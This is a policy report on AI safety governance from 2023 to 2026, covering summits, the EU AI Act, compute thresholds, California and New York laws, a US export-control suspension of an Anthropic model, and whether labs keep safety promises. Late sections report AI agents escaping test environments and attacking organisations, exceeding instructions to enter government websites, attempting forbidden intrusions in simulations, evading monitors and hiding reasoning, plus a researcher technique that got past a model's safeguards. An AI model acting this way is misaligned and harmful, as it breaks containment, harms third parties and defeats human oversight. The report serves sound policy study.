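Britain's AI safety institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million from the Conservative government. Five months after Labour took office, Leicht judged that the new government was mostly upholding Conservative commitments on AI safety. Leicht saw this as an exception to a pattern of failed or endangered policies elsewhere. The institute was a small technical body with few powers over companies, so Labour had little to gain by closing it.

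Labour itself changed the institute in February 2025, shortly after an international summit in Paris, renaming it the AI Security Institute. The institute announced it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus acknowledges that the new name could be mostly branding, but points out that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The institute continued to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

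Labour had also made a stronger promise in its 2024 manifesto, of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In August 2025 Kraus found the government still delaying legislation, although it had published a plan for taking advantage of AI's opportunities. By the end of 2025, eighteen months after the manifesto, Labour had kept the institute it inherited but had not introduced a bill to fulfil its own promise.

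### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The host of the international AI summits changes each time and has considerable influence over the agenda. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dealt mainly with severe risks from the most capable models. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where safety shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit.

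By the time that deadline arrived, France, the summit's host, had other priorities. It called the February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on economic opportunities, including more than €100 billion in investment. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit. The United States and Britain both refused to sign its statement. The companies' promise had given the Paris summit a role in checking their progress, but the French government had not made that promise and had little reason to centre the event on it.

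India held the next meeting, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its stated themes were people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered topics such as skills, science and wider access to computing power. These were natural priorities for a country with few frontier labs and many people who could benefit from cheaper AI services. Switzerland is due to host a summit in Geneva in 2027.

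The Group of Seven, whose presidency rotates every year among large democracies, changed direction similarly. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it produced a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing for biological threats. According to a former Biden adviser quoted by Kraus, the code drew heavily on pledges that companies had made to the White House. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the group issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety".

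Some commitments expired. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies pledged to reduce the risks their products posed to elections. The pledge ended with the year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Technical cooperation, which does not need a new mandate from each host, fared better. Kraus notes that several national institutes continued to test models together, and that Britain continued to support the *International AI Safety Report*.

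### Turnover and changes of mind

A change of governing party best explains the end of Executive Order 14110. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump kept that promise. Biden and Trump disagreed about whether the order did more good than harm, which is little evidence of how far ahead either was looking. The change to the US institute also followed the election, although its testing work continued.

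Several other reversals happened without a change of leader. In 2022 France, under President Emmanuel Macron, proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, with Macron still in office, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Meanwhile the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that high compliance costs could kill it. Kraus uses this case to argue that Trump's election cannot explain the whole retreat from safety, since France changed its position a year earlier. In the United States, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a major AI law in 2024 and by 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such state laws.

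These cases fit the competition explanation better than the electoral one. France proposed the rules before it had a national champion to protect and opposed them once it had one. New evidence can also move a government toward more oversight, as it did in 2026 when the Trump administration began to consider testing models before release.

An election in one country can also change policy in another. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to avoid quarrels with Trump became less willing to pursue AI policies that Washington disliked. This complicates the explanation for the stalled British AI bill, which otherwise looks most like a result of short time horizons because the government made a promise, stayed in office and put off the difficult part. Passing the bill would have become politically harder for Labour after January 2025, even if its ministers cared as much about the distant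 future as when they wrote the manifesto.

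## What happens when a law takes longer to make than the technology it governs?

Unlike Britain, the European Union passed a binding law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the Act's duties will not apply until August 2028. California and New York passed narrower laws that leave companies to write most of the rules. The US Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026, when it used a 2018 statute to restrict two AI models three days after their release.

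### The EU AI Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposed few or none on the rest. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can help a student with an essay and a bank with a loan decision.

The European Parliament debated general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the chatbot's popularity still surprised EU legislators. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position six days after the launch. It wanted some high-risk requirements to cover general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions for the Commission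 to settle later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give most of the legal dates below.

| Date | Step in the law | Model release near that date |
|---|---|---|
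| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 (June 2020) |
| December 2022 | Council agrees its position | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | Google's Gemini (December 2023) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
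| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | |

Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the whole European market. The voluntary Code of Practice appeared on July 10, 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook, about three weeks before these duties began. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes heated discussions over the code's contents.

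For the first year, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce, and its AI Office held technical discussions with them instead. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that discussions will remain the office's first choice. The office may also lack the staff to do much more than hold discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

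### The digital omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of sixteen months. AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts has until August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

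The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and some national governments had not set up the authorities to supervise companies. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a company that makes recruitment software must ensure that its product is accurate and robust, but without a standard the company has to guess which tests a regulator will accept.

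EU governments also wanted to help European businesses compete. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release published by the EEAS, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called the amendments steps towards "a more competitive European Union". According to Lawfare, the Commission's proposal would have delayed the duties until as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council instead fixed December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems, so companies can wait until then even if the standards are ready earlier. This suggests that late standards were not the only reason for the delay. But fixed dates also make planning easier, and the regulation cites legal certainty as a reason for the change.

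The postponement is weak evidence that the EU has retreated from regulating frontier labs. Lawfare notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The duties added late to the Act began on schedule, while the EU delayed many of those in the original proposal.

The omnibus also shows that EU legislation can move faster. It took about eight months to go from proposal to law, while the Act took more than three years. Amending an existing law is easier than designing a new one, and the August deadline gave negotiators a reason to hurry. Parliament and the Council also used the omnibus to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. They agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it took effect on December 2.

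### Why a computing threshold ages

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations. Biden's executive order had set the threshold at 10^26. Such a threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a regulator need not judge what the model can do. But it is a good guide to danger only while training determines most of a model's ability.

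That link has weakened. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after initial training and from giving models more computing power when they answer questions. A model may use the extra power to work through a problem in steps, or to produce several answers and compare them. Its abilities can therefore rise after its developer finishes training it.

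The philosopher Toby Ord works out what this means for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computation per answer

All three quantities are in powers of ten, so using ten times as much computation per answer has about the same effect as five times as much training, since 10^0.7 is about 5. A model trained with 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU threshold, should perform like a model at the threshold if it uses about 27 times the usual computation per answer. With 10,000 times the usual computation, it should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 calculations, which is also above the former US threshold.

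Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. Extra computation helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more of it. It is also expensive because someone must pay for it with every answer, though a person with a few important tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, might be willing to pay.

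Training is also becoming more efficient. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 calculations when negotiators agreed on the Act three years ago would now need between about 5 × 10^22 and 10^24. Developers can save more computing power by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to stay below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models.

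The threshold still covers the leading labs' largest models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the biggest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. The models it misses are likely to be smaller ones that can do what the largest could a few years earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Lowering it would cover more models, including many harmless ones. Ord argues that counting the computation used to produce answers would be harder, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how someone used it.

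### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation to produce them.

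Leicht concludes more broadly from the bill's failure that advocates who want rules for future dangers must describe them vividly, and lose credibility if the dangers are slow to appear. Leicht's example is AI-assisted biological weapons, which some policymakers came to see as more urgent than the evidence then justified. The campaign also left an organised opposition, much of which had not softened when the bill's supporters made concessions. Leicht would have preferred to seek binding rules only once the risks were more tangible, but acknowledges that this advice is less persuasive if dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

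California's next attempt succeeded when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws leave most of a safety framework's content to the company that must publish and follow it. This makes the laws less likely to go out of date, since a company can revise its framework as its models change, but it also lets the company decide how much it will be legally obliged to do.

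Anthropic took advantage of this freedom. Its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained detailed if-then commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, saying it lists levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

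The legally binding framework that Anthropic had adopted under SB 53 therefore promised little, and its detailed policy remained voluntary. Breaking a promise that appeared only in the detailed policy would not violate the framework. The company may have been following cautious legal advice. A law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules, but not for writing vague ones, gives them a reason to be vague. Using the detailed policy for compliance would not have made its promises permanent, because the law allows companies to amend their frameworks.

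Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, sees the open-ended wording of SB 53 as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so technologists should take the lead. The EU's experience gives this view some support. Its high-risk duties stalled partly because they depended on technical standards that were not ready.

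Gallagher agrees that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but replies that companies write weak ones for themselves. If a company's own standard is low, an audit against it would reveal little, as with the White House accord. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards under government supervision, as happens in US accounting. Gallagher's argument shows that self-written rules can be weak, but not that SB 53 made Anthropic less careful. Without the law, the company might have published no binding document.

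SB 53's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, a level Gallagher reports Anthropic was approaching in early 2026.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override them. According to Gallagher, its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace the state laws. The recommendations had no legal force, and the order did not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the prospect of an override could still weaken compliance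 with both laws.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

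Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and a report of their work had reached the government. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this fear was exaggerated, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that government testers at CAISI considered both its old and new safeguards extremely strong.

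The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this restored access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about new ways around its safeguards.

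The order shows that a government can act within days when it already has a law it is willing to use. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export regulations, so it did not need a vote in Congress or a public consultation. The EU, by contrast, took more than five years from the first proposal to gain the power to have a model withdrawn.

Commerce gained some of this speed by stretching its powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that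 power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. They govern who may receive a technology, so the letter would have let American criminals use Fable 5 while denying it to law-abiding Canadians. The letter set no safety standard that Anthropic or its competitors could aim for. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with a clear and fair process.

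The government soon influenced another release without a similar order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed and presented the restriction as short-term. The action against Anthropic may have made the request harder to refuse, but OpenAI was already working with the administration on a process for future releases.

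Fast action of this kind does not necessarily make labs keep their promises. In the keep-or-break model, a quick penalty helps because a lab can avoid it by keeping its word. The Commerce Department did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety commitment, and the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If labs believe officials might suspend a model whether or not its developer has kept its promises, the threat gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but little extra reason to follow their own safety frameworks.

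## How do release schedules affect which safety promises companies keep?

Frontier labs release flagship models every few months, and many of their safety promises are due just before a release. A lab may have promised to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish the results or add safeguards. If that work is unfinished on the planned release date, the lab can delay a model that is otherwise ready to sell, release it anyway, or decide that the promise does not apply to it.

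### How often do the labs release models?

The table counts releases that a company presented as its most capable general-purpose or coding model at the time. It leaves out some versions, so the true average intervals may be shorter than shown.

| Company | Releases counted | Average interval, at most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December), GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.6 (by July), GPT-6 Astra (September) | 11 weeks |
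| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November), Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Fable 5 (June) | 14 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 24 weeks |

Some gaps were much shorter than the averages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is dated September 3, the day the company released GPT-6 Astra. By September 22, OpenAI (2026) had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's safety report. Within another week it had decided to hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

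Frequent releases do not necessarily mean rushed testing, because a lab can test one model while it trains the next, and a small update may need less testing than a new design. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be a better measure of whether testing was rushed, but companies rarely publish it.

### Time for safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The company replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time on question sets but does little to speed up trials with human volunteers.

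The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a release date outweighed a safety concern. Two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that, according to the employees, OpenAI introduced no extra controls afterwards. It also reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development.

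Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Better protection during testing might therefore have stopped it, although the employees may have asked for something different. Any time OpenAI saved by pressing ahead was probably much less than the two weeks of training it later gave up.

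OpenAI's security problems had causes besides its release schedule. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the company had far fewer products to launch. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, blamed rapid growth and a greater interest in beating competitors than in strengthening infrastructure, according to 杨. On that view, competition also caused the tight release dates.

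### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight pledges to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

Researchers divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of them independently scored every company on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

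OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 52 percent overall and 17 percent for the security of model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 percent for weight security, but only five companies scored anything and none scored above 66.7, so the average cannot exceed 21.)

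These scores measure disclosure, so a low score may mean only that a company did not publish what it did. Just one of the eight pledges required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its weights. High scores can also mislead. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. OpenAI shared the top score for weight security, but less than two years later outside researchers told the Times they had found serious security flaws at the company.

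A company could get a perfect score by doing what it would have done without the pledge. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want that information. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better.

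### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. Its 37 indicators range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence on these indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

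| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on the judgment of the reviewers, who each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the seven disagreed. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

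The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. This finding does not depend on the institute's grades, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. The best-known example is Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise in February 2026.

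In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also downgraded persuasion as a risk, which Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called a mistake in an email to Fortune (2025). The clause about rivals is good evidence for the competition explanation because it makes another company's behaviour a reason to relax a promise, a condition that a merely impatient lab would not need.

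### The Seoul deadline

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies made the easy promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also made the difficult promise to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time.

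The largest American labs mostly met the deadline. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit began, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the French summit. But METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories were then ten months late. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the original signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish full frameworks.

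xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a fuller version six months after the deadline. Counting xAI as on time would give a company credit for a document with little in it. The promise to publish was easy to check, but the summit hosts set no penalty for a late or empty framework.

### Promises that fall due at a release

Several disputes arose because a company released a model and critics believed that its own rules required more testing or stronger safeguards first.

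The mildest case was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted that such reports were fairly standard in the industry. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. The wording of the White House pledges supports OpenAI, because they apply to models more powerful overall than a company's previous best, and GPT-4.1 beat only some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests.

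In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating meant the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it could not reliably measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depend on a condition the company cannot yet reliably test for, which is a serious flaw in an if-then commitment.

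Google faced a similar complaint a week later. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that takes longer to reason about difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance.

A Google spokesperson first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had evaluated the model further and found it safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate the update, since it says it did, but users and critics could not confirm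 this in the week before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

xAI had set itself the clearest rule of all. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe to be false when someone pressures them to. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it only chats. A later general model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. This may mean that the limit influenced its training, or that xAI trained the model to do well on the test.

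OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued that they had followed their own rules, and no one outside the companies had the authority to overrule them before release. Short release cycles make this problem worse. Google, for example, had released another model by the time critics had examined the updated Deep Think.

### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

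Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he did not publish figures.

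The wording of OpenAI's promise makes a breach difficult to prove. OpenAI set no annual schedule, so it could have planned to provide most of the computing power in the third and fourth years. The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's total computing power grew. After tenfold growth, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would have been only 2 percent of the total. In May 2024, however, the team was competing for scarce chips with products that could earn money immediately, while its own results were years away.

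This looks more like short-term thinking than the disputes over individual releases do. Keeping the promise meant giving up chips immediately for a distant benefit, and the promise could be useful even if no rival matched it. But competition could also explain the outcome, because OpenAI needed the same chips to keep up with other labs.

### Cases where a lab held back

Labs sometimes delay models even when the delay is expensive. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that the company said it needed more safety tests because nobody can recall published weights.

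OpenAI held back much more in 2026. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had breached its research systems, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models for about two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework.

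On August 7 OpenAI announced that it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if a model's abilities advanced faster than safety work (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, so a delay could have hurt OpenAI more than usual.

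OpenAI said its new safeguards would be very costly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the safeguards would increase the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent. Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack had alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

During the slowdown, OpenAI mostly moved computing power from Astra-class models to other work. In the week after August 7, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models received 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

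OpenAI also decided for itself when the promise applied. On September 1 it announced in one statement that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's tests supported part of this judgment. In a simulation based on the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

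Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework during the training pause. The changes could have made the framework stricter or looser, but a company has a conflict of interest when it revises a rule that one of its models is subject to at the time.

In September, OpenAI held back again, pausing training of its most advanced models after disclosing further cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites. On September 28 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised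 behaviour. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it had a strong product on sale while it worked on the problem.

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their joint endorsement made slowing down less risky for each lab, although OpenAI had begun its first pause well before then.

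In October, three former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They feared that it might abandon a recent safety commitment. OpenAI told NPR that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and was keeping the commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

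### Are cheap promises kept more often than costly ones?

The keep-or-break model predicts that labs will most often keep promises that require few resources, come due soon and are easy to check. The cases above give this prediction some support.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | When due | Can outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Low | At release | Yes | All 16 White House signatories did so |
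| Publish a safety framework | Low | February 2025 | Yes | Most large US labs on time; at least 8 of 20 signatories late |
| Offer rewards for finding flaws | Low | No date | Yes | Average score of 34 percent |
| Withhold a model that lies too often | A delayed product | At release | Yes | xAI exceeded its limit within a week |
| Add misalignment safeguards | Possibly a delayed product | At release | Partly | Disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex |
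| Give 20 percent of computing power to safety research | High | Over four years | No | Reportedly not kept |
| Slow a model with Critical cyber ability | High | When it reaches the threshold | Partly | OpenAI slowed Astra for several weeks |

The Seoul commitments to publish frameworks and to pause are useful to compare because the same companies made both on the same day. The large labs published their frameworks, but four of them later weakened their promises to pause. Publishing was less demanding, more immediate and easier to check than pausing, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The more demanding promises in the table also tend to be harder to check.

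Companies do not always keep promises that are easy to check. Rewards for reporting flaws are cheap and easy to verify, since they only work if the company advertises them, but eight of the sixteen White House signatories scored zero on that pledge. xAI defined its limit on lying as a single score on a public test, then exceeded it almost immediately. These cases suggest that making a promise easy to check does little good if nobody penalizes companies for breaking it.

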